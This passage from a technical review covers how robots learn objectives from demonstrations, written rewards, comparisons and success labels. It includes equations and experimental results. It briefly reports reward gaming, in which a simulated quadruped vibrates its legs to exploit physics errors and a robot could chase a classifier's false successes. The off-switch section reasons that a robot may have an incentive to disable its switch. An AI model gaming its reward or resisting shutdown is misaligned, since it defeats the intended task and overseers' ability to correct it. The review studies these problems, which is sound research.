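2. The language model GPT-4.1 writes programs that estimate progress from these points.
3. A numerical search tunes the constants in each program on three of the five demonstrations.
4. The method keeps programs that also do well on the other two, and GPT-4.1 revises them.

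A good program recognises the stages of the task, and its estimate rises steadily during a demonstration. The robot's reward combines a success signal with potential-based shaping from the program. The paper compares this reward on a real arm with a retrained version of ReWiND and with the success signal alone.

| Task | Training time | Success signal alone | ReWiND | *Beyond Pixels* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
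| Opening a box | 20 minutes | 0/20 | 8/20 | 20/20 |
| Inserting a peg | 20 minutes | 0/20 | 5/20 | 20/20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 60 minutes | 0/20 | 0/20 | 9/20 |

ReWiND also reached 20 out of 20 on the first two tasks after 40 minutes, so the program's advantage on those tasks was speed. The difference was larger when the team reused the box reward after moving the box, turning the camera by nearly 45°, or swapping in a different box. After 30 minutes of new training in each case, the robot succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts with the program and in 0 to 10 with ReWiND. Unlike the pouring cost, this reward could train new policies, though all the boxes had the same kind of hinge.

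The program's restricted form seems to be part of the reason. When the team replaced the program with a neural network that used the same tracked points, the reward matched progress in the successful demonstrations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97. But it was worse at recognising failure, scoring 0.60 instead of 0.80 at ranking good and bad attempts.

Five demonstrations are enough only if they are varied. When the team confined the demonstrations in a simulated lever task to an eighth of the usual range of positions, the ranking score for objects in new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17.

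The method also assumes that progress never has to reverse. If a peg jams, the robot must pull it back before trying again, and the shaping gives it a negative reward for this. The robot recovers the loss when it reinserts the peg, so pulling back can still be the best choice, but the robot may take longer to learn this.

Another addition gives lasting credit for reaching milestones, so that dropping an object at the end does not erase the credit for lifting it. The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged applies to tasks without a time limit. If an attempt stops at a fixed time, the milestone credit is left over, as with any potential that does not end at zero. This should seldom matter, because a robot that finishes the task has normally passed every milestone.

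### What people still chose by hand

None of these systems learned its whole objective from demonstrations.

| System | What the objective could depend on | Other choices people made |
|---|---|---|
| Crusher | Features from hand-built perception software | The planner, the loss, the type of cost function and the example routes |
| Milton Keynes cart | Average height, variation in height and visibility of each map cell | The network, the grid, the set of possible movements and the collision threshold |
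| PR2 arm | Position and speed of the gripper, plus visual features for pouring | A penalty on motor torque, and a preference for costs that change smoothly and fall during a demonstration |
| ReWiND | Video and a written instruction | The example tasks, the rule that progress equals elapsed time, the success signal and the bonus |
| *Beyond Pixels* | Tracked points on selected objects | The criteria for a good program, the milestones, the success signal and the demonstrations |

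Some of these choices function as rewards, though they aren't called that. The PR2's torque penalty is a written cost term that no demonstration can change. ReWiND's rule about elapsed time has a similar effect. It would count the pause at the start of a typical recording by Cowling as about 16% of the task, although the arm had not yet moved.

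## Experiments that treat a written reward as evidence of the goal

A designer may have tested a robot's reward only on grass and dirt, but the formula may also give a value to lava. An ordinary planner uses that value even though nobody has checked it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

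### From the written reward back to the intended one

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The reward is a weighted sum of features. Given the written weights w̃ and the training environment M̃, the probability that the designer's true weights are w is:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int e^{\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_v}\,dv$$

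P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. The feature totals φ̃ describe what the robot does in training when it follows the written reward, so w^⊤φ̃ is the value of that behaviour to a designer whose true weights are w. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and when it is zero the written reward carries no information. The normalising constant Z̃ sums the same expression over every reward v the designer could have written, with φ_v as the feature totals that v would produce.

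Suppose a robot can reach its target by crossing 12 cells of dirt or by crossing 10 cells, 4 of them grass. Dirt is worth −1 per cell, and under the written reward the robot takes the dirt route. The true value of grass may be −1 or −2 per cell. Lava, which is not on the training map, may be worth +8 or −10. Let β be 1, and suppose half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to the dirt route and half to the grass route.

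| Value of grass | Value of lava | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +8 | 25% | 6% |
| −1 | −10 | 25% | 6% |
| −2 | +8 | 25% | 44% |
| −2 | −10 | 25% | 44% |

The dirt route contains no grass, so it is worth −12 in every row, and only the normalising constant distinguishes the rows. If grass is worth −1, the route the designer rejected was worth −10, which is better than the dirt route, so rejecting it would be an odd choice. If grass is worth −2, the rejected route was worth −14, which is worse. The odds on lava stay even whatever value the written reward gives it, because neither training route crosses any.

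Calculating Z̃ exactly is usually impossible, because there are too many possible rewards and each requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. The first samples a limited number of rewards. The second sums over paths instead of rewards, which turns the problem into maximum-entropy inference from demonstrations. In the second, the robot uses the written reward to plan a path in the training environment, then learns from that path as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

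### Planning around lava

The robot now has a map where the direct route crosses 6 cells of dirt and 2 of lava, and the detour crosses 14 cells of dirt.

| Route | If lava is worth +8 | If lava is worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 10 | −26 | −8 | −26 |
| Around it | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives across, because averaging over possible rewards is the same as planning with the average reward, so the uncertainty doesn't affect its choice. A robot that compares worst cases goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst case, using a sample of weights from the probability distribution. Finding the worst weights separately for each step worked better than finding one worst set for the whole route, probably because no single sample then has to include the worst value for every terrain.

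Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the robot measures every route relative to crossing the lava, crossing always scores 0, while going around scores −24 or +12. Going around now has the lower worst-case score, so a robot planning for the worst case crosses the lava. In the team's tests, the best reference was the robot's typical behaviour in the training environment.

The main experiments used a simulated grid with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test maps. In the easiest version, the robot had a feature for lava that the designer had never needed. In another, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements per cell. The cautious robot entered lava in fewer runs than one that followed the written reward literally. All methods did much worse when the robot received the output of a terrain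 classifier that had not been trained on lava, because the classifier was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava cell as the target.

The team generated the rewards in these experiments instead of having a person write them, so the results show that the method can work when its assumptions about the designer hold.

Caution can also reduce the robot's reward. If the unknown terrain is worth +8, the robot gives up 24 points by going around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava.

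The amount of caution is adjustable. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a grid example in which an algorithm learns from demonstrations and one tile has an unknown reward. When the robot plans with the average reward, it values the shortcut across that tile at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the robot takes the detour. If the value falls in proportion to the penalty, the robot switches at about one standard deviation. Someone has to choose how many standard deviations to subtract, and that choice affects the robot's behaviour as much as a written weight would.

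*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the written one, and trains the policy against the worst reward that fits this assumption. This improved worst-case results in five simulated environments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the policy learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

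### One reward for each environment

Designers usually test a reward in several environments, and a change that corrects the behaviour in one can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and then combined the results. With θ for the true weights and θ̃ᵢ for the weights written for environment M̃ᵢ, the combined probability is:

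$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

Each factor in the product is the probability that a designer with true weights θ would write θ̃ᵢ for environment i, as in inverse reward design. The formula uses only the path that each reward produces. Averaging the written weights instead could go wrong, because a person might use −2 and −4 on one map and −20 and −40 on the next.

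The team tested the method with 30 people on a grid with five maps, and with 60 people on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move past a person and a vase. Participants, recruited online, adjusted weights with sliders until the robot's path matched a target path. Each participant designed one reward for all the environments and also a separate reward for each environment.

Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less *regret* (the amount by which the robot fell short of the best possible true reward) in new environments. Ratings for ease of use were 84.6% higher.

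Part of this gain could have come from the statistical inference rather than from dividing up the work, so Ratner and colleagues applied inverse reward design to the single shared rewards as well. Separate rewards still produced less regret in both studies, which is good evidence that dividing the work helps.

Further tests on the grid, with 20 people for each new set of maps, showed when the advantage shrinks.

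| What varied | Separate rewards helped most with | The advantage shrank with |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain types on each map, out of five | 3 or 4 | 2 or 5, where the two methods did about equally well |
| Number of maps | 5 | 3, 7 or 9, where the time saved was no longer significant |
| Number of rewards that produce the target path on a map | Many | Few, where the drop in regret was no longer significant |

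If every map contains all five terrains, writing a separate reward for each map is no simpler, because a person has to balance all five each time. With only two terrains per map, the balance is easy to find whether the rewards are written separately or together. When the researchers varied how many rewards would produce the target path, separate rewards still produced less regret overall and took less time.

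These participants could see the path they had to reproduce. An engineer tuning a real robot must also decide how far the arm should stay from a vase, and the studies did not test whether separate rewards help with that decision.

### Asking the designer questions

A reward that works in training shows which behaviour the designer likes best there, but not how the designer ranks the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets for a customer who would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. The customer adjusts the reward until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight, without noticing that the reward has no penalty for overnight flights, so the program later buys a cheap overnight ticket.

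The method would ask the customer to choose between two rewards, one that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but if they are otherwise alike, choosing the $8 flight shows that avoiding a night in the air is worth at least $2 to the customer. Questions about second-best options can reveal much more than the designer's final choice. With five candidate rewards, naming the best has only five possible outcomes, while comparing pairs can distinguish all 120 orderings.

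The program chooses the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. It does not count uncertainty about the answer that comes only from the designer's likely mistakes, since an answer can be hard to predict without being informative. In a second kind of question, the designer sets one or a few weights while the program fixes the others.

In simulation, as few as five randomly chosen questions, each with a few options, led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Well-chosen questions did better still and often recovered the true reward. But the simulated designers made the kind of random errors that the method assumes, and Mindermann and colleagues had not yet tested it with people.

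### Starting from a demonstration

The same approach works with other evidence. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) present DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. The method starts with a demonstration and refines the result with comparisons. Engineers still choose the features, but nobody writes the weights.

DemPref first uses a demonstration to narrow the range of plausible weights. It then generates pairs of movements, chosen so that either answer will rule out many of the remaining weights, and the person picks the better movement in each pair. In three simulated tasks, learning from comparisons alone took 20 to 35 questions to reach the accuracy that DemPref reached with one demonstration and 10 questions. On the robot-arm task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, probably because the demonstrations were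 poor and led the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

In the user study, 15 people trained a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Each person trained it once using DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and once using inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. They then watched the robot work in a changed scene. More people said the DemPref robot did the task better, and more said they would choose DemPref for a similar task. For each question, a preference this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.0201).

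In many cases, the other robot did not even try to reach the goal, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer in one of the test scenes. People had steered the arm with a keyboard and found it difficult. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a choppy demonstration that stopped short of the goal, given by a user with extensive experience controlling robots.

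Palan and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that both systems would do about equally well with a simulated user. The difference with real users is therefore probably due to the poor demonstrations, and it might be smaller if people could guide the arm by hand. The baseline may also have been weak, because the team's formula for learning from demonstrations leaves out the normalising constant, which contained all the information in the grass example.

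Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from the designer's written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction that is added to it. On benchmarks where agents could game the original reward, this took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. If the written reward is wrong in only a few situations, the comparisons can focus on those.

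### Keeping the objective uncertain

All these methods collect evidence first and then let the robot act on it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a team that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that learning and acting should happen together. They describe a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

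$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$$

where s is the state, a^H and a^R are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and it has to work out what that is. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring them coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

The game gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If the person makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 on their own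 items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, but here a person has a reason to act differently because the robot assumes this. In simulations of 500 different goals on a grid, demonstrations designed to teach led to less regret than demonstrations that earned the most reward, because an expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited other good spots.

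*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that uncertainty also affects whether a robot accepts being switched off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, who knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 5 because the person will stop the robot in the bad case. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting gains nothing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the robot and the person have different information, the robot may have a reason to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational.

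### Missing features and mistaken models

The set of possible rewards still has to include the true one. If a robot describes terrain by amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no weighted sum of colours that captures what the designer wants. Mindermann and colleagues tested a version of this problem. They gave simulated designers a reward in which features interact, but the program assumed a weighted sum. The program became confident and then did badly in new environments. This is worse than remaining unsure, because a confident robot has no reason to ask questions or wait for permission.

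Questions about the training environment cannot reveal the value of lava if the environment contains none. The tool in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* therefore favours test environments where the designer's next reward should be most informative. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. In tests with experts, the tool led to fewer violations of rules about collisions, leaving the road and stopping than choosing environments at random or by difficulty did. If an expert adds a feature, the tool can reinterpret all their earlier rewards with that feature included. But it can propose an environment with lava only if someone has built a simulator that contains lava.

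Shi and Knox address the problem earlier, by selecting reward terms from a diagram of how outcomes cause one another, but the reward still omits any outcome that nobody puts on the diagram.

The model of the designer can also be wrong. Inverse reward design treats mistakes as random, but many experts in the hungry-thirsty study made the same mistake, and some of their rewards failed only in the harder layouts. A robot that assumed an expert had checked every layout might conclude that the expert didn't mind hunger. If it knew which layouts the expert had tested, it could remain unsure about the others. The robot's conclusions also depend on β. In the grass example, raising β from 1 to 5 increases the probability that grass is worth −2 from 88% to more than 99.99%, given the same written reward.

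### Computing cost and a test with people

Reasoning about many possible objectives takes a lot of computation. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* has to solve a planning problem for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment, so 1,000 rewards and 100 environments would require 100,000 plans per round. For the cooperative game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner can find the best pair of policies by tracking the state and the robot's probabilities for θ, which takes much less computation than tracking everything both players have seen. The resulting problem is still hard, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) addresses how to solve it faster.

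*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

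Standard reinforcement learning mostly failed at this task. Early in training, the assistant placed most blocks incorrectly, which lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

The team also compared eight models of how people build. Models that assumed people build almost perfectly predicted real people poorly and built much too fast. The best models combined planning with imitation of five recorded people.

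| Builder working alone | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| Real people | 80% |
| Model trained by reward alone | 99% |
| Model trained by imitation alone | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 75% |

The imitation and combined figures are for models trained on all the recordings. Real people then worked with an assistant trained with the combined model and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They rated an assistant trained to imitate a human helper at 1.7 and an expert human helper at 4.0.

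This is good evidence that the computation required no longer limits the approach to toy problems. No features were missing, because a grid of blocks can describe every possible house exactly. The assistant could also correct its estimate of the goal during the game. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

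## Experiments that combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning

Demonstrations can replace part of a written reward without anyone inferring an objective from them. They can show a robot where to start or how to move, so the written reward can be simpler. Many robots now learn this way, some with a written reward that is only a single number for success.

### A head start for a robot hand

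Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated hand with 24 movable joints to carry a ball to a target, turn a pen to a given angle, open a latched door and hammer in a nail. The written reward was sparse. In the hammering task, for example, the hand succeeded only when the whole nail was in the board.

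The DAPG method starts by cloning a policy from 25 demonstrations. For three of the tasks, people recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality while wearing a sensor glove. The cloned policy usually failed. In the hammering task, it often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail.

Reinforcement learning then improves the clone, while the demonstrations continue to influence it. Each update follows the direction

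$$g = \sum_{\text{robot's attempts}} \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)\,w_k$$

$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^{k} \times \max A$$

A is the *advantage*, the return from an action minus the policy's average return from the same state. The first sum makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, and the second makes the demonstrated actions more likely regardless of their return. The demonstrations need to stay in the update because examples of swinging a hammer don't help a policy that cannot yet hold one. Their influence fades as the round number k rises, and by round 50 the factor 0.95^k is about 0.08.

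The table gives the hours of simulated motion each approach needed to reach a 90% success rate.

| Task | Demonstrations and sparse reward | Dense reward alone | Sparse reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 | Never |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

On the three tasks with human demonstrations, DAPG took between a third and a seventeenth as long as training on a dense reward. The speedup on the pen task appears even larger, but its 3.3 hours exclude the time spent training the policy that supplied the demonstrations. The team used that policy, which had trained for a long time on a dense reward, because people could not feel the pen in virtual reality.

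The demonstrations also affected how the hand moved. Policies trained on dense rewards used strange grips, and the one that carried the ball performed poorly when the team changed the ball's size and weight. The DAPG policy performed better, although it too had trained with only one ball. Rajeswaran and colleagues think that people's strategies are robust in ways hard to put into a formula. People still had to define success, supply the demonstrations and choose the two constants in w_k, though the results were not very sensitive to the constants.

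DAPG did less well in a later test on physical arms. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, gave it 200 demonstrations for each of three tasks. It succeeded 8% of the time at inserting a memory card, 18% at fitting a car dashboard panel and 72% at flipping an object in a pan. They attribute this to DAPG keeping the policy too close to the demonstrations. The physical robots also had to work from camera images, whereas the simulated hand received the exact position of every object.

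### Learning a style from a dog

A short reward can describe what a robot should do and leave out how it should move. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for matching a commanded velocity v̂ and turning rate ω̂:

$$r_{\text{task}} = w_v\,e^{-\lVert \hat v - v\rVert} + w_\omega\,e^{-\lvert\hat\omega - \omega\rvert}$$

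The robot followed the commands accurately by vibrating its legs at high speed. This exploited errors in the simulator's physics, and the movements were too violent to try on a real robot. Engineers usually add penalties to discourage such behaviour. The published reward that the team used for comparison had 13 extra terms, including ones for torque, jerky commands and collisions.

*Adversarial motion priors*, a technique from computer animation, replace those terms with recorded motion. A network called a *discriminator* looks at two successive states and gives a score D for whether they came from the recordings or from the robot. It trains to output 1 for the recordings and −1 for the robot, by minimising

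$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[(D-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[(D+1)^2\big]$$

plus a term that keeps training stable. The robot's reward combines the task with a score for style:

$$r = 0.35\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.65\,r_{\text{style}}, \qquad r_{\text{style}} = \max\big(0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big)$$

When the discriminator outputs −1, the robot gets no style reward. If the robot's movement becomes indistinguishable from the recordings, the discriminator's best output is 0, which gives the robot a style reward of 0.75. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so movement unlike the recordings that scores well early on may stop scoring well later.

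People still have to choose the two weights. Suppose vibrating the legs earns a task score of 1 and a style score of 0, while a natural gait earns 0.9 and 0.75. With the team's weights, vibrating earns 0.35 in total and the natural gait about 0.80. If the weights were 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style, vibrating would score higher, with 0.90 against 0.885.

The 4.5 seconds of recordings showed a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. The team adapted them to the robot's proportions and trained for 16 hours on one graphics card. The table shows results in simulation. *Cost of transport* is the power used divided by the product of weight and speed, so lower is better.

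| Source of style | Speed when told 0.8 m/s | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.8 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog recordings | 0.77 | 1.52 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 13 written terms | 0.88 | 1.67 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| None | 0.82 | 1.61 | 8.00 | 5.18 |

An engineer choosing by speed alone would have picked the vibrating policy. Across the four speeds tested, the policy with the learned style used 21–32% less energy than the one with written terms. The comparison covers only one written reward, and an engineer who cared about energy could have raised its small torque penalty. Still, the comparison shows that a few seconds of recordings can replace a long list of written terms, and the resulting policy also worked on a physical robot. The robot switched from pacing to cantering when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, though nobody had written a rule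 for changing gait.

The hand-written terms penalised large contact forces directly. The recordings contain only positions and velocities, so a robot that lands harder than a dog loses style reward only if its movement also differs.

### Copying whole performances

Motion priors ask only that the robot move in a similar way. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, instead trained a humanoid to follow a particular recording of a person from moment to moment. The reward is

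$$r = \sum_{\chi} e^{-\bar e_\chi/\sigma_\chi^2} \;-\; \big(w_1 P_{\text{joints}} + w_2 P_{\text{jerks}} + w_3 P_{\text{collisions}}\big)$$

The sum has one term each for position, orientation, velocity and rotational velocity. In each term, ē is the mean squared error over selected parts of the body, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The three penalties P are for joints reaching their limits, abrupt changes in commands and the robot hitting itself. People chose σ, the penalty weights w and the parts of the body to compare, but they used the same settings for every motion, whereas some earlier systems needed separate tuning for each one.

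The team picked 25 recordings at random from a collection of 40, most of them about three minutes long, and the policies completed all 25 in simulation. The team also tested 29 difficult excerpts on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, which performed two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn. The paper lists the motions the robot performed but not how many attempts each took, and it mentions occasional failures when the robot lost track of its position.

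For the hardest recordings, success depended on where practice started as well as on the reward. Policies for three long recordings still did not complete them after 30,000 rounds of training when practice started at random points, but did so within 10,000 rounds when practice started more often just before the moments where the robot tended to fail. The reward was the same in both cases, so the earlier failures came from the training rather than the objective.

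A policy that tracks a recording cannot walk to a place of the user's choosing. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion model on walking data from many tracking policies, then steered it with a written cost while the robot moved. To send the robot to a goal g, the cost is

$$\sum_t \big(1-e^{-2d}\big)\lVert p_t - g\rVert^2 + e^{-2d}\,\lVert v_t\rVert^2$$

where p is the predicted position, v the predicted velocity and d the current distance in metres. At 2 m, 98% of the weight is on getting closer. At 10 cm, 82% is on slowing down. An engineer can change this cost without retraining the model.

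How well such a cost works depends on what the model predicts. The robot obeyed a sequence of joystick commands in 80% of 50 runs when the model predicted the positions of body parts, but never when it predicted joint angles, even after careful tuning. The cost can select only from movements the model has learned, and the model often gets stuck when the needed movement is very different from the current one.

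### Practice with a person at the controls

Luo and colleagues built HIL-SERL for arms that learn by practising on the physical robot. The process has four steps:

1. An operator steers the arm through successes and failures for about five minutes. This gives roughly 200 camera views of success and 1,000 of failure, which train a classifier to recognise a finished task.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
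3. The robot practises, with the classifier's verdict as its reward. Half of each training batch comes from the human data and half from practice.
4. The operator watches and takes over briefly when the robot gets stuck. These corrections join the human data.

The robot maximises its expected discounted return under the reward

$$r_t = 1 \text{ if the classifier detects success, otherwise } 0$$

with a small penalty for using the gripper on tasks that involve grasping. Luo and colleagues avoided dense rewards because they take a long time to design for each task.

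The table compares HIL-SERL with a version of DAgger in which the operator also takes over. Both had the same number of practice attempts and a similar amount of human help.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success: DAgger | Success: HIL-SERL | Time taken: DAgger | Time taken: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
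| Cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% on any one task. HIL-SERL and DAgger received similar amounts of human help, so the difference in their results comes mainly from how they used it. DAgger copies both clumsy and good corrections, while reinforcement learning also takes into account whether a correction led to success.

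Corrections mattered most for precise work. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel, but it flipped the object in the pan every time. Without demonstrations or corrections, it failed at all three tasks.

The robots got faster because of the discount factor, γ, which was 0.97 for the memory card task, with ten decisions a second. If an attempt ends at the first success, finishing in 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23 and finishing in 8.3 seconds is worth 0.08. A 4.8-second method that works 35% of the time would therefore score higher than an 8.3-second method that never fails. This did no harm here because HIL-SERL's fast policy was also reliable. On a task where faster methods are less reliable, an engineer would have to choose γ much more carefully.

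The classifier can also be wrong. The memory card classifier was 97% accurate, so it would make about three errors in the 100 decisions of a full-length attempt. If those errors were false successes, the robot could learn to seek them out, as it could with any learned reward. Where necessary, the team added examples of such errors to the classifier's training data.

Newer work builds on this system and tests it on other robots. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, uses HIL-SERL as a baseline on five physical tasks and also uses 20 demonstrations and human corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for learning the entire task with reinforcement learning and for doing too little to handle changes in the camera images.

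### Success labels for a large model

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used similar ingredients to improve a vision-language-action model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, had robots fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. A person labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and the software turned the label into a reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

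A successful attempt therefore loses one point per step, and a failed one loses a further C_fail points. The constant sets how much risk is worth taking to save time. Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions a second and can fold a shirt in 100 seconds with some risk of failure, or in 150 seconds with none. The fast method saves 2,500 points. If C_fail is 25,000, the fast method scores higher on average as long as it fails less than 10% of the time. Amin and colleagues say only that they chose a large constant.

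Updating a model with billions of parameters by ordinary reinforcement learning is difficult, so the method, RECAP, trains the model by imitation instead. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If its prediction falls from 1,000 to 900 over 50 steps, the robot has progressed 50 steps more than predicted, so the advantage is 50. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The model learns to imitate all the actions, given their labels. When the robot is in use, the model receives the positive label so that it produces the better actions.

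The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10%. They always counted human corrections as positive because they assumed the operator was right.

The final model completed more than twice as many espresso and mixed-laundry tasks per hour as it had before practice, with about half as many failures. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except mixed laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

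Two results suggest that the labels mattered and that the gain did not come from more practice data alone. Robots trained on the same data with two other reinforcement learning methods folded far fewer shirts per hour. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number folded per hour by 50%.

### Learning from failures

A cloned policy has little use for its own failed attempts, because nobody wants the robot to imitate them. Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, put those attempts to use without changing the policy at all. In their method, Q-Planning, the cloned policy proposes N short sequences of actions, a_1 to a_N. A separate network, Q, estimates how likely each is to lead to success, with earlier success counting for more. The robot then carries out a weighted average:

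$$\bar a = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,a_n, \qquad w_n \propto e^{Q(a_n)/\lambda}$$

Q trains first on the demonstrations and then on the robot's own successes and failures, with a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. A person chooses the temperature λ. If two proposals have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the better one gets 98% of the weight when λ is 0.1 but only 60% when λ is 1. The more even weighting could be a problem when one proposal goes left around an obstacle and the other goes right, because their average may go straight into it.

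On a physical robot with two arms, five rounds of practice, each with 20 attempts per task, raised the success rate from 40% to 90% for stacking cups and from 25% to 80% for putting something into a wallet. Retraining the policy on its successes alone reached only 55% and 30%, which suggests that the failures contained much of the useful information. The gains are large enough to be convincing even with so few attempts, but results on two tasks are weak evidence about others.

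The cloned policy also protects the robot from errors in Q. In one simulated test, the team added random noise to the policy's actions and let Q choose among the results. Success did not improve, which the team attributes to Q giving falsely high values to unfamiliar actions. When Q chose among the policy's own proposals, success rose from 90% to 93%, or six more successes in 200 attempts. However, Q-Planning cannot find a solution that the cloned policy would never propose.

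### What a success label leaves out

A success label is also a written objective, because someone has to decide what counts as success. The table gives three of the rules for deciding this, with examples of attempts that would get the same label.

| Task | Rule for success | Different attempts with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Memory card | Fully in the slot, without triggering the lock | One that strains the circuit board and one that doesn't |
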